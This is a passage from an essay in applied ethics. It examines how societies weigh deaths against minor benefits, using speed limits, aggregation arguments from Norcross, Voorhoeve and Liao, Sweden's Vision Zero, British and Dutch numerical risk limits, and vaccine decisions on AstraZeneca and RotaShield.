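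Anyone who sets a limit by weighing lives against time will reach a cutoff speed, above which the time saved is no longer worth the extra deaths. Farmer calculates that going from 65 to 70 miles per hour saves at most 6.6 minutes per 100 miles, and going from 75 to 80 saves only 5. Each increase raises the death rate by about the same percentage, so it adds more deaths per mile at higher speeds. The cutoff depends on the value placed on a life, which is why the department and the states would choose different limits. The test is a ratio of deaths to hours saved, not a total number of deaths, so a country with ten times as much traffic may accept ten times as many deaths.

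### From speed limits to headaches

Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, argues that anyone who accepts deaths for convenience should also accept a claim that most people find outrageous, which he calls "life for headaches". The claim is that it would be permissible to kill an innocent person to prevent enough minor headaches, each lasting an hour.

He reaches this conclusion in small steps. One death is less bad than some large number of severe mutilations. Those mutilations are less bad than some larger number of slightly less serious injuries, and so on through broken and sprained ankles to mild headaches. If each item is worse than the one before it, the headaches at the end are worse than the death at the beginning.

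You could block this conclusion by saying that, at one of the steps, no number of the lesser harms outweighs the greater one. Norcross thinks the step down from death is the most likely place for this, but it would mean that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of everyone in the universe. The other steps are even harder to reject, since the two harms in each are more alike. Appealing to vagueness doesn't help much either, because anyone who rejects the conclusion still has to say that not all the steps are true.

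You could also accept every step but deny that "worse than" carries over from one end of the list to the other. Norcross imagines a runaway trolley whose driver must choose between one death, a million broken legs and ten billion headaches. Suppose the death is better than the broken legs, which are better than the headaches, which are better than the death. Whatever the driver chooses, another option is better, so a consequentialist driver can't act rightly.

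The speed limit example is meant to make the conclusion easier to accept. A national limit of 50 miles per hour would almost certainly save many lives, but most people don't think governments are obliged to impose one. Some people tell Norcross he has convinced them that governments do have this obligation. He replies that the same argument would require a limit of 40, then 30, and finally a ban on private cars.

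Norcross goes through eight differences between the two cases and argues that none of them matters morally. One is that we can't name the victims of higher speed limits. Norcross imagines that almost everyone in New York has died in an accident, and the governor drops a hydrogen bomb on the city before anyone can find out who survived. The governor still kills the survivors, and not knowing their names makes this no better. Norcross also rejects the claim that the victims voted for the system, since only about 39 per cent of eligible voters took part in the 1994 congressional elections, and children can't vote.

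A more promising difference is that the government doesn't kill road users or intend their deaths. Norcross replies with the case of Fred, who is carrying the only cure for an outbreak of minor headaches in the next town and hurrying to catch a train there. He passes a drowning baby, and will miss the train if he saves it. Fred wouldn't kill the baby or intend its death by running on, but leaving it to drown seems just as wrong as killing someone to prevent headaches. So a constraint against killing can't be the reason that sacrificing a life to prevent headaches seems wrong. Anyone who thinks Fred must stop, however many people have headaches, needs another objection to the chain argument.

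### Counting only harms that are close enough

In *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, Voorhoeve (2014) defends a form of partial, or limited, aggregation. On this view, smaller harms can add up to outweigh a larger one, but a harm counts only if it is serious enough compared with the worst harm on the other side. For Voorhoeve, preventing enough cases of paralysis can matter more than saving a life, but preventing headaches can't, however many there are.

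In a later manuscript, *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (2015), Voorhoeve proposes that a harm counts against a death if you could permissibly prevent it for yourself instead of saving a stranger's life. For example, saving a stranger would be admirable, but you are allowed to spend your own money on preventing your own paralysis instead. You aren't allowed to let the stranger die to avoid a headache.

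Many people's judgements fit this pattern. Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and academics, in which 64 per cent said that enough cases of paralysis could outweigh a death but no number of headaches could. Another 4 per cent said both could, and 31 per cent said neither could. He warns that the sample isn't representative, even of philosophers.

The test gives a reason for drawing a line but doesn't settle exactly where it falls. For example, it isn't clear whether you may save your own thumb, or your hearing in one ear, instead of a stranger's life. The implications for roads are also unclear, because Voorhoeve considers only decisions whose outcomes are certain. You plainly can't let a stranger die to arrive seven minutes earlier, so if we judge a speed limit by what eventually happens to people, no amount of time saved could justify a single death.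 But each driver has only a weak claim against a tiny extra risk, so if we judge the limit by risks instead, saving seven minutes might be enough to count against that claim.

Critics have focused instead on how these views seem to break basic rules of rational choice. In *On Limited Aggregation*, Patrick Tomlin imagines a choice between saving one person from death and saving ten from a severe impairment. Suppose we should save the ten. Now add a hundred people with a mild impairment to each group. The hundred added to the dying person's group count, because the worst harm on the other side is a severe impairment, but the hundred added to the ten don't, because they compete with a death. So we may now have to save the dying person's group, even though we made the same addition to both.

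Norcross's chain also causes problems. Suppose you should save ten people from severe impairment rather than one from death, and a thousand from mild impairment rather than the ten, but the dying person rather than the thousand. Your choice between the ten and the thousand can then depend on whether you could still save the dying person, even if you weren't going to. Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, argues that this circular pattern causes two problems for Voorhoeve, and that his attempt to solve them fails.

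A defender can say that these rules apply to which outcomes are better, not to what we owe people, since what you owe one person may depend on who else needs help. That is plausible for the circular pattern but much less so for Tomlin's case, where nobody's situation has changed and the dying person's side wins only because both sides gained a hundred people.

### A fixed line between kinds of harm

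The philosopher Matthew Liao and a co-author avoid these problems with what they call the Threshold Approach, which draws one fixed line instead of comparing each harm with the worst harm on the other side. Above the line are claims to what human beings need to pursue the basic activities of a good life, such as close relationships, gaining knowledge and play. Death, paralysis and the loss of a limb are above the line, while liver spots, grazes and hangovers are below it. Claims above the line can be added together, so saving enough people's legs can be more important than saving a life. Claims below it never count against claims above it, however many there are.

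Each harm always falls on the same side of the line, so adding the same people to both groups can't change the verdict. Norcross's chain of comparisons fails where an injury stops interfering with basic activities.

This has some uncomfortable results, which Liao and his co-author accept. If you could either save one person's limb or give a million people a million dollars each for luxuries, you would have to save the limb. On the version they prefer, you don't even have to prevent liver spots in ten people rather than five.

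They answer the objection that the line is arbitrary by arguing that being unable to pursue a good life is different in kind from being uncomfortable, and that the difference matters morally. This explains why there is a line and roughly where it is. No one has given as good an explanation for requiring 1,000 lives to justify torture.

The explanation is weaker for harms close to the threshold. In their example, a one-inch cut barely interferes with basic bodily functions and a 0.9-inch cut doesn't interfere with them at all. It follows that you should save one person from a one-inch cut rather than any number of people from 0.9-inch cuts. It also follows that enough one-inch cuts, but no number of 0.9-inch cuts, could outweigh a death. Liao and his co-author reply that the two cuts differ more than they seem to, since only the longer one damages something the person needs.

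This works if the longer cut reaches a tendon, but many harms get worse smoothly. A minute of paralysis is probably below the line and five years of it is above, so at some point a slightly longer paralysis must start to count against a death. Liao and his co-author say the line could be blurred, with no definite answer for the durations in between. But the paralysis still goes from counting for nothing to possibly outweighing a death just because it lasts somewhat longer. Floris and Timmer's objection about moral status, that so much shouldn't depend on a small difference, applies here too. There is a good explanation for roughly where the line falls, but a poor one for why crossing it makes such a large difference.

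Applied to the eventual harms of road traffic, the approach rules out nearly every speed limit in force. Nobody needs to arrive seven minutes earlier to have a good life. Slower roads would matter only when they kept people from hospitals, jobs or family, and that might not happen until the limit was very low. Keating, in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, argues similarly that safety should come before benefits because serious injuries prevent people from pursuing almost any of their aims. Keating also notes that American health and safety rules often require more than the efficient level of precaution. Speed limits look lax by comparison, and someone who thinks they are about right has to defend them on other grounds.

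### Whether each driver gains in prospect

A higher speed limit differs from Fred's choice between a baby's life and other people's headaches because it spreads both the danger and the benefit over most of the people who use the road. If each of them would rather have the faster road and its slightly higher risk, the government can justify the limit to every one of them without weighing some people's minutes against other people's lives. We often make such choices for ourselves. If ten million people drive to a pharmacy for headache tablets, and each runs a one in ten million risk of dying on the way, we should expect one death, but nobody has acted unreasonably.

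Whether this defends the 1987 change depends on the numbers. A 40-year-old who expects to live to 80 has about 350,000 hours left. If one person dies for every 125,000 hours saved, each hour this driver saves carries a 1 in 125,000 risk of death, which shortens their life expectancy by about 2.8 hours. That looks like a bad trade, especially since time in a car has some value. But Ashenfelter and Greenstone counted each vehicle's time once, however many people were in it. If every car carried two people, the loss would fall to 1.4 hours. If the higher limit also caused only half as many extra deaths as they estimated, the loss would fall to 0.7 hours, and the driver would gain time overall.

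The defence also fails for people who share the danger but not the benefit. Norcross mentions pedestrians, passengers in vehicles that go no faster, and people who die from the extra pollution without ever using the road. According to TRIP, pedestrians and cyclists made up 21 per cent of American road deaths in 2025. Few of these deaths occur on rural interstates, so the defence is stronger there than on a city street where commuters drive fast past other people's homes.

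The defence also fails when someone's prospects are already bad. New York could justify its tunnel to workers who each faced a small risk and earned a wage for it, but it couldn't justify leaving a trapped worker to die by telling him it was a good bet. This also answers Norcross's example of the governor, because the bomb makes every survivor's prospects far worse, whether or not anyone knows their names. The defence depends on how the policy changes each person's chances. A government that could easily find out who would die shouldn't be able to use it by choosing not to find out.

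But if only prospects mattered, they could justify torturing one person to save only two, as with Wonnell's strangers. Almost anyone who accepts a constraint against torture would reject that. The road case seems different because nobody uses the victims to produce the benefit, so this defence of speed limits needs a constraint as well as good odds.

### Sweden's Vision Zero

In 1997 Sweden's parliament adopted Vision Zero, a policy with the long-term goal that road traffic should kill or seriously injure nobody. Its designers rejected the idea that faster travel could make up for a death. They also moved much of the responsibility from drivers to the people who build and run the roads. Drivers will always make mistakes, they argued, so engineers should design roads on which a mistake isn't fatal.

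On this approach, the speed limit should depend on what the human body can survive. The designers suggested about 30 kilometres per hour where cars might hit pedestrians, 50 where cars might hit each other from the side, 70 where they might collide head-on, and higher speeds where a barrier separates the two directions. These limits have a rationale that a round number of deaths would lack. But a pedestrian's chance of survival falls gradually as speed rises, and some die even at 30, so someone still had to decide what chance was good enough.

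Sweden hasn't applied these limits everywhere, and many rural roads without a central barrier still have limits of 80 or 90. Its road planners, like those in other countries, use a value of a statistical life to compare the costs and benefits of projects. The government also sets interim targets well above zero. The first was at most 270 deaths in 2007, and about 470 people died. The next was at most 220 in 2020, and about 200 died, in a year when the pandemic reduced traffic. Officials could reasonably have chosen 250 or 200 instead of 220, and no one concluded from the missed 2007 target that the roads had to close.

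The policy may still have made a difference. Swedish road deaths fell from about 540 in 1997 to just over 200 in 2024. In 1997 Americans were about two and a half times as likely as Swedes to die on the roads, and they are now about five times as likely. Americans drive more, and other European countries without the same policy also cut their road deaths, so Vision Zero can't be the whole explanation. But an official who has to treat every remaining death as a failure has a reason to keep looking for improvements even when a cost-benefit calculation would favor stopping.

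A defender of Vision Zero can say that an unacceptable death is one the state must work to prevent, even if it can't prevent them all at once. Rebuilding roads takes decades and a lot of money, but lowering a speed limit doesn't. Sweden could reduce the limit to 70 km/h on every rural road without a central barrier and save lives within the year. Instead, it has chosen to keep traffic moving while it builds the barriers.

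## Britain's numerical limits on the risk of death

Britain's regulator of safety at work, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has published the yearly risks of death at which it would expect an activity to stop. The idea came from Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station and recommended in 1986 that HSE tell the public what levels of risk it considered tolerable. Until then, mostly experts had discussed such risks, and some of them thought the public only wanted to hear that there was no risk. HSE published its figures in 1988, revised them in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992) and set them out for industry in general in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001).

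HSE calls a risk "tolerable" if society will live with it for the sake of some benefit, provided it is properly controlled. Individuals may still object to it.

### The three bands

HSE sorts risks into three bands. It calls a risk unacceptable if it is so high that no ordinary benefit could justify it. The operator must then make the activity safer or stop, though HSE allows for exceptions such as emergency crews saving lives. A broadly acceptable risk is so low that HSE won't usually press for improvements. Any risk between those levels is tolerable only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable.

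Each boundary is a yearly risk of death to one person. The tolerable band begins at 1 in a million and ends at 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. HSE calls these figures guidelines, not rigid benchmarks.

HSE bases the upper limit on the idea that everyone has a right to a certain level of protection. Below the limit, it mainly compares costs with benefits. A pure cost-benefit test has no upper limit, so it could approve a job with a 1 in 10 chance of death if the product were valuable enough. Threshold deontology reverses HSE's order, since it upholds the victim's right at first and allows weighing only when enough lives are at stake.

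### Where the limits came from

To set the limit for workers, HSE looked at the most dangerous jobs that large groups of people were already doing. It concluded that coal-face miners, roofers and offshore oil workers had a yearly risk of death of around 1 in 1,000, though gaps in the statistics made this hard to measure. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots had a higher risk. A worker who spent 40 years at the 1 in 1,000 limit would have about a 1 in 25 chance of dying from the job.

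This method bases the limit on the risk workers tolerated, which may be more than they should have to tolerate. Some miners had few other jobs to choose from. If mining had been twice as deadly, the same reasoning would have produced a limit of 1 in 500. The jobs have also become safer. In 1999/2000 the yearly risk of death was about 1 in 13,000 in farming and forestry, 1 in 14,600 in mining and quarrying, and 1 in 21,400 in construction. The most dangerous jobs in each industry were riskier than these averages, but HSE said in 2001 that its upper limits "rarely bite".

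HSE then divided the workers' limit by ten to get a limit of 1 in 10,000 for the public. People who live beside a plant haven't chosen the risk and don't earn a wage for bearing it, so they have a good claim to more protection than the workers. That doesn't explain why they should have ten times as much, rather than five or twenty. HSE pointed out that 1 in 10,000 was also the average risk of dying in a traffic accident at the time, but called this a coincidence.

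Michael Barnes, the lawyer who led the inquiry into a proposed nuclear station at Hinkley Point, examined the same figures and suggested stricter ones. He proposed a limit of 1 in 100,000 for the public and an average of no more than 1 in 5,000 for workers at the plant. HSE adopted his public figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, because engineers could meet it, but kept 1 in 10,000 as the public limit for industry in general. It treated his figure for workers as a check for managers, since a company could change its average just by counting different people.

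The lowest boundary has the best explanation. HSE compared a 1 in a million risk with the risk of electrocution at home, which doesn't lead people to change their behaviour. In 1992 a 20-year-old man had about a 1 in 1,100 chance of dying within a year, so a 1 in a million risk would have added only about a thousandth to it. Cost also supports the boundary. In 2001 HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million, so removing a 1 in a million risk entirely was worth about £1 a year per person, and very few safety measures cost that little.

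Even so, the same arguments would support 1 in 500,000 or 1 in 2 million almost as well. All three boundaries are powers of ten, though nothing in the evidence points to such round numbers. They are arbitrary in the same way as the voting age and the numbers in Ellis's legal model.

### From one person's risk to a country's deaths

The figures look very different when we apply them to everyone in the United Kingdom.

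| Yearly risk | Where HSE uses it | Expected deaths a year if 67 million people each ran it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Limit for workers | 67,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | Limit for the public | 6,700 |
| 1 in 100,000 | Benchmark for new nuclear stations | 670 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Top of the broadly acceptable band | 67 |

HSE's public limit protects the people most exposed to a large plant, and few people live that close to one. If a plant had 200 neighbours who were all at the limit, it would kill one of them every 50 years on average. HSE did not mean that the country should tolerate 6,700 deaths a year from industry. But in the later debate about Covid, people used these limits to judge a risk that almost everyone faced.

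HSE also recognises that a risk can be low for each person and still too high in total, but it hasn't said what total would be too high. In 1988 it suggested that a whole programme of modern reactors should cause no more than one considerable accident in 10,000 years. By 1992 it had decided that it couldn't say how many reactors were tolerable and should limit the risk from each plant instead. A committee studying the transport of dangerous substances also couldn't decide whether any national level of risk should count as intolerable.

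### Accidents that kill many people at once

HSE has a separate criterion for disasters at large industrial sites. It considers the risk intolerable if an accident that kills 50 or more people is likely to happen more often than once in 5,000 years. The limits on individual risk wouldn't always prevent this. Suppose that 10,000 people live around a chemical works and that an explosion would kill 50 of them, depending on the wind. If an explosion has a 1 in 5,000 chance of happening each year, each resident's risk is:

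1/5,000 × 50/10,000 = 1 in a million.

Each resident's risk is at the edge of the broadly acceptable band, but the risk from the site as a whole is at the limit of what HSE will tolerate.

The disaster criterion comes from Canvey Island in the Thames estuary, where oil and gas installations stood close to homes. Nussey (1992) describes two major public inquiries into the danger there. According to an article published by the International Atomic Energy Agency, *Risques inhérents aux différentes sources d'énergie*, improvements to the installations would cut the individual risk from 530 in a million a year to 130 in a million. The lower figure is about 1 in 7,700, slightly above the public limit that HSE later adopted. After Parliament discussed the studies, ministers decided that the risk would be just tolerable once the improvements were made.

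It is odd to base a national standard on what ministers accepted at one site, where moving the plants or the residents would have been very expensive. The number of deaths paired with the 1 in 5,000 chance also changed. In the main text of its 1992 document, HSE gave 1 in 5,000 as the yearly chance of an accident at Canvey causing more than 1,500 casualties. An appendix on the transport committee's work used the same figure for an accident that kills 500 people, and by 2001 HSE was using it for one that kills 50.

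The transport committee allowed an accident that killed a tenth as many people to happen ten times as often, so under its rule a 50-death accident would have been tolerable once in 500 years. The 2001 criterion is ten times stricter, yet HSE still traced it to the ministers' decision about Canvey. There may be good reasons for the stricter figure, such as rising public expectations, but the Canvey decision can't be one of them. The figure is arbitrary in the sense that nobody has adequately explained it.

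Public reaction can also outweigh these numbers. In 1993 four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay. The government's advisers noted that the risk of death from such activities had been low, and that Britain normally reserved licensing for dangers such as explosives and nuclear plants. After a public consultation, the government still introduced licensing for adventure centres.

### The duty to keep reducing risk

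British law requires employers to consider reducing a risk to workers even when it is just within the limit, at 1 in 1,001 for example. In *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), the court held that an employer must weigh a risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse to act only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

Suppose that 100 workers each face a yearly risk of 1 in 2,000, and that a new machine would halve it for 20 years. Leaving out injuries and the usual discount for future benefits, the machine would prevent

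100 × 1/4,000 × 20 = 0.5 deaths,

which is worth £500,000 at HSE's 2001 value. If the machine costs £1.2 million, an ordinary cost-benefit test would reject it. Under the gross disproportion test, the employer probably has to buy it, because the risk is near the top of the band. If each worker's risk were only 1 in 200,000, halving it would be worth £5,000, and nobody would expect the employer to spend much more than that. Whether the employer can afford the machine makes no difference. In most cases HSE doesn't ask for this calculation at all, and checks whether the employer follows good practice in the industry.

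This makes the upper limit much less abrupt, because an employer just below it must already spend far more than the benefits seem to be worth. Floris and Timmer recommended something similar for moral status. But a small jump remains. An employer just below the limit can refuse a further improvement because it costs too much, while one just above it must make the improvement or stop the activity, even if that means going out of business. The jump would disappear only if the amount that employers had to spend rose without limit as the risk approached 1 in 1,000, and HSE accepts that some costs are unjustifiable even close to that limit.

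The lower boundary matters even less, because the law still requires employers to take reasonable precautions against risks below it, and HSE sometimes intervenes. In the late 1990s the average yearly risk of death from gas was about 1 in 1.5 million, but HSE still took action against landlords who skipped safety checks.

Britain's precise numerical limits rarely decide anything. How much employers must spend depends on the test of gross disproportion. In 1992 HSE described this as a multiplier that is applied to the value of the benefits and grows with the risk, but the courts never said how large it should be. Neither HSE nor industry wanted them to, because both saw drawbacks in regulating by "(arbitrary) numbers".

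That may change. In 2011 a judge in the UK's highest court called the test "an unjustified gloss" on the statute (Nail, 2025, *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*). The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* argued that the government, rather than individual regulators, should set the national standard for tolerable risk. The government responded in *Building our nuclear nation* (2026). According to the law firm Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*, ministers plan to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation and asked an expert panel to report by June 2026 on how the nuclear industry applies HSE's framework. At the end of September, *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported that some of the promised clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90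 days late.

If Parliament chose a multiplier of three, say, employers would know what the law required, but people could reasonably ask why it wasn't two or five. This would replace a vague test with a conventional one, which seems an improvement if the main worry is that regulators treat similar plants differently. It would be worse for workers whose employers now spend more than they need to because they can't be sure how a court would rule.

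### Stricter limits in the Netherlands

Other countries have chosen very different limits. Water Power Magazine's list of tolerable-risk criteria gives the Dutch limits as 1 in 100,000 a year for existing facilities and 1 in a million for new ones, compared with 1 in 10,000 for large industrial plants in Britain. Primatech's *Understanding risk tolerance criteria* (2012) explains that the Dutch limits apply to places, whether or not anyone is there, which makes them stricter than the figures suggest. A house can be over the limit even if its owners are away half the time.

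Dutch officials gave a reason for 1 in a million. They started with children aged 10 to 14, the group least likely to die, whose yearly risk of death was about 1 in 10,000, and decided that a hazardous plant should add no more than 1 per cent to that risk. This is a better starting point than the risks of mining, because it measures the danger a plant adds to a life that would otherwise be very safe. But 1 per cent is a round number too, and using 5 per cent instead would give 1 in 200,000.

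The Dutch also treat large accidents more severely. Under their guideline for industrial sites, an accident that kills 50 people should happen no more than once in about 2.5 million years, while Britain's criterion is once in 5,000 years. The Dutch guideline requires an accident that kills ten times as many people to be a hundred times rarer. Someone who only counted deaths would require it to be ten times rarer. To ask for more, the Dutch must think that a hundred deaths at once are worse than a hundred separate deaths, and they have to say how much worse.

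Cost seems to explain some of the differences. Since 2017 the Dutch flood standard has limited the yearly risk of death for people living behind dikes to 1 in 100,000, ten times the limit for a new plant. Much of the country is below sea level and can't be moved, whereas a new plant can be built somewhere else. HSE makes a similar distinction. It advises against most new housing where a resident's yearly risk would be more than 1 in 100,000, because refusing permission for new homes costs little compared with making an existing plant safer.

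The gap between the two countries is probably smaller in practice than on paper, because British operators have to reduce risks well below the limit when they can. HSE estimated in 1992 that most people living near a nuclear station built to its revised principles would have a yearly risk of about 1 in a million, which is the Dutch limit for new plants. But the choice of limit still matters to someone whose yearly risk from an old chemical works is 1 in 50,000. That is twice the Dutch limit for existing plants, but in Britain the works can stay open unchanged if the owner shows that the cost of making it safer would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

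## Vaccines that kill a few of the people who receive them

The Oxford–AstraZeneca Covid-19 vaccine was very safe by HSE's standards. By 31 March 2021, Britain had given 20.2 million doses, and its medicines regulator, the MHRA, had received 79 reports of an unusual blood clot together with a low count of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. Nineteen of those people had died, 11 of them under 50. That is about one death per million doses, and HSE rarely presses for improvements when a yearly risk is that low. Yet by mid-April, official advisers were recommending other vaccines for young British adults, and Denmark had stopped using this one altogether.

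Unlike a chemical works, a vaccine saves lives as well as taking them. JCVI (2021), the committee that advises British ministers on vaccination, cited an estimate that Covid vaccines of all kinds had prevented at least 6,000 deaths in the first three months of the year. Officials could compare one harm to health with another, without having to put a price on a life.

### An age limit that moved

On 7 April the MHRA said that the vaccine's benefits still outweighed its risks, and recommended no age restriction. On the same day JCVI advised offering healthy adults under 30 a different vaccine, if one was available. The MHRA was judging whether the vaccine did more good than harm, while JCVI was deciding which vaccine to offer to whom. A month later, JCVI's *Use of the AstraZeneca COVID-19 (AZD1222) vaccine* (2021) extended the advice to healthy people in their thirties.

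The Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication, a Cambridge group that helps officials explain risks, compared the clots in each age group with the intensive care admissions the vaccine would prevent over 16 weeks (*Communicating the potential benefits and harms of the Astra-Zeneca COVID-19 vaccine*, 2021). The low infection rate in the table is 2 new infections a day per 10,000 people, roughly the British rate in March 2021, and the high one is 20, roughly the rate at the peak of the second wave. The table gives clots and admissions per 100,000 people vaccinated.

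| Age | Clots caused | Admissions prevented, low infection rate | Admissions prevented, high infection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 6.9 |
| 30–39 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 24.9 |
| 40–49 | 0.5 | 5.7 | 51.5 |
| 50–59 | 0.4 | 10.5 | 95.6 |
| 60–69 | 0.2 | 14.1 | 127.7 |

The vaccine did slightly more harm than good to people in their twenties at March's infection rate, but it would have done them six times as much good as harm at the winter peak. For this group, the benefits and harms are equal at about 3 infections a day per 10,000 people.

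The same figures largely explain why the age limit then rose to 40. By 30 April the infection rate had fallen to about 0.6, according to the centre's update, *Latest data from the MHRA on blood clots* (2021). At that rate the vaccine would prevent about 0.8 admissions per 100,000 people in their thirties, the same as the number of clots in the table. The MHRA had also received more reports of clots, including some older cases that were reported late. The Specialist Pharmacy Service's *JCVI advises on COVID-19 vaccine for people aged under 40* gives 242 by 28 April, or 10.5 per million doses, more than twice the earlier rate. If the clot rate had risen by the same proportion at every age, the vaccine was now causing about 2 clots per 100,000 people in their thirties, and doing more harm than good. For people in their forties it would still have done slightly more good than harm, preventing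 about 1.7 admissions and causing 1.4 clots per 100,000.

Australia had far less Covid than Britain. Its June 2021 guidance, *Weighing up the potential benefits against risk of harm*, used a low scenario of 29 infections per 100,000 people over 16 weeks, compared with about 2,240 at Britain's March rate. Scaling the British figures down to the Australian rate gives about 0.18 admissions prevented and 0.2 clots caused among people in their sixties. That month Australia raised the age below which it preferred another vaccine from 50 to 60.

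These limits could reasonably have been somewhat different. The clots happen once, soon after the first dose, but protection continues, so counting the benefits over 32 weeks instead of 16 would have made them outweigh the risks for people in their twenties, even at March's rate. The comparison also left out long Covid and the infections that vaccinated people don't pass on. And it treated a clot as equivalent to an admission to intensive care, although about a quarter of the people with reported clots had died. The ages of 30 and 40 are round numbers too, but this mattered little because people of 29 and 31 faced almost the same balance of risks.

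### How long it is worth waiting for a safer vaccine

The table compares the vaccine with no vaccine, but most young adults in Britain faced a different choice. If an equally good vaccine that doesn't cause clots is available immediately, nobody of any age has a medical reason to take the riskier one. If people would have to wait for it, the Winton Centre pointed out, the comparison also has to include the risk of catching Covid during the wait.

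We can use the table to estimate how long a wait is worthwhile. At March's infection rate, each week without a vaccine cost people in their thirties 2.7 ÷ 16 ≈ 0.17 admissions per 100,000. Avoiding 0.8 clots was therefore worth a wait of

0.8 ÷ 0.17 ≈ 5 weeks.

For people in their twenties it was worth waiting about 22 weeks, for those in their forties about 10 days, and for those in their sixties less than two days. At the winter peak even people in their thirties should have waited no more than four days.

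Britain published its threshold together with the circumstances in which it would lapse. JCVI recommended an alternative for people in their thirties only where that would cause no substantial delay. This advice depended on infections staying low, enough supply of the other vaccines, and the programme keeping up its speed and uptake. If any of these got worse, the committee said, any approved vaccine was better than none for this age group.

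Denmark made the same comparison and went further, dropping the AstraZeneca vaccine from its rollout. In *Denmark continues its vaccine rollout without the COVID-19 vaccine from AstraZeneca* (2021), Søren Brostrøm, director of the Danish Health Authority, basically agreed with the European regulator that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks. But Denmark had its epidemic under control, had other vaccines, and had vaccinated many of its older people. Brostrøm said he "would not hesitate to use the vaccine" if Denmark were in a severe third outbreak.

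The Copenhagen Post's *Denmark first country in the world to completely axe AstraZeneca vaccine* reported that dropping the vaccine would mean a three-week delay. On the British figures for March, a three-week wait was worthwhile for people under 40 but not for anyone older. Denmark's decision therefore made sense for most of the people still waiting. It was harder to defend for a 55-year-old whose appointment was cancelled, although Danish and Norwegian records had shown more clots than expected. The Taiwan FactCheck Center reported that from May, Danes who didn't want to wait could choose the vaccine after seeing a doctor.

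### RotaShield

With Covid, countries with different epidemics made their own decisions within weeks of each other. With an earlier vaccine, one country's decision settled the matter for the rest. Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in small children, and in August 1998 the United States licensed RotaShield, the first vaccine against it. By July 1999 American officials had received 15 reports of intussusception, in which one part of a baby's bowel slides into the next and blocks it. They told doctors to stop giving the vaccine, and in October the manufacturer withdrew it.

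Murphy and colleagues (2001) estimated in *Intussusception among Infants Given an Oral Rotavirus Vaccine* that the vaccine caused one case of intussusception for every 4,670 to 9,474 babies vaccinated. Experts later settled on about 1 in 10,000. American hospitals can nearly always treat the condition, and fewer than 1 in 100 affected babies there die, but without treatment it is usually fatal.

Rotavirus was then killing roughly 440,000 children a year, almost all of them in poorer countries. In the United States it killed between 20 and 60 a year. Of every million American babies, rotavirus would have killed between 5 and 15, while RotaShield would have caused about 100 blocked bowels and at most one death. In poorer countries rotavirus killed about 3,500 of every million children. Even if the vaccine had prevented only half of those deaths, and every baby with a blocked bowel had died,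 it would have saved 1,750 children for every 100 it killed.

The Canadian ethicist Charles Weijer argued in the *British Medical Journal* in 2000 that the vaccine's benefits might outweigh its risks for children in developing countries, even though Americans had rejected it. At a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva that year, people from those countries raised the practical objection that no health minister could easily tell parents that a vaccine too dangerous for American babies was good enough for theirs.

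Giving every child's life the same weight will produce different verdicts where the dangers differ, even though it may seem to call for a single standard. A minister in a poor country who approved RotaShield would have been responding to a rotavirus death rate hundreds of times higher than the American one. A more serious complaint is that the rate was so high partly because these children lacked clean water and clinics that could rehydrate them. It seems unfair to ask poor families to accept a riskier vaccine because the world has failed to provide these things, but withholding the vaccine wouldn't have provided them either.

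There was also good reason for caution in 1999, because oral vaccines often work less well in poor countries and nobody had shown how well RotaShield would work there. That was a reason to continue trials, but the manufacturer had stopped making the vaccine, so the American decision effectively ended its use everywhere. Two replacements, each tested on more than 60,000 babies, came into wide use only from 2006. If RotaShield had reached one in ten children in poorer countries and prevented half of the rotavirus deaths among them, it would have saved about 22,000 lives a year until then.

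The replacements also caused blocked bowels, though less often. Patel and colleagues (2011) estimated that one of them caused about five deaths a year in Mexico and Brazil and prevented about 1,300. Both countries kept using it.

### Whether a fixed number could ever be right

Suppose a regulator had rejected any vaccine that killed more than one person per million. RotaShield might just have passed in the United States, where it would have done the least good. It would have failed in poorer countries, where it would have saved the most babies, because babies there are more likely to die of the blocked bowels it sometimes caused. The AstraZeneca vaccine would have been near the limit for everyone, including people in their sixties, who had by far the most to gain.

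The smallpox vaccine killed roughly one or two of every million people vaccinated for the first time, and for decades Americans thought this risk well worth taking. The United States stopped routine vaccination in 1972, when the vaccine was as dangerous as before but the country had not had a case of smallpox for more than twenty years.

A fixed count can still be useful as an alarm. After fifteen reports, American officials suspended RotaShield while they investigated, and they didn't need to know first whether its benefits outweighed its harms. But it would be a mistake to use the same count to decide the outcome of the investigation.

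Comparing a vaccine with the alternatives has a weakness too, because governments partly determine what the alternatives are. A government that fails to order a safer vaccine can truthfully say that the riskier one is the best available. Bellamy made a similar point about an air force that had prepared only to bomb cities. Officials can use the comparison to decide what to do today, but it doesn't excuse the earlier decisions that left them with a poor choice.

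### Deaths the programme causes

So far, a death from the vaccine has counted the same as a death from the disease. Many people think a death from the vaccine should count for more. A baby killed by RotaShield was healthy before receiving a vaccine the state recommended, and might never have become seriously ill with rotavirus. The American withdrawal is hard to explain if we count deaths equally, since the vaccine would probably have saved more American babies than it killed. But officials also worried about confidence in other vaccines and expected a safer rotavirus vaccine.

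Psychologists have found this attitude in ordinary people. In *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, Ritov and Baron (1990) asked people about a disease that kills 10 in 10,000 children and a vaccine that prevents it but can itself kill. Many refused the vaccine even when it would kill fewer children than the disease.

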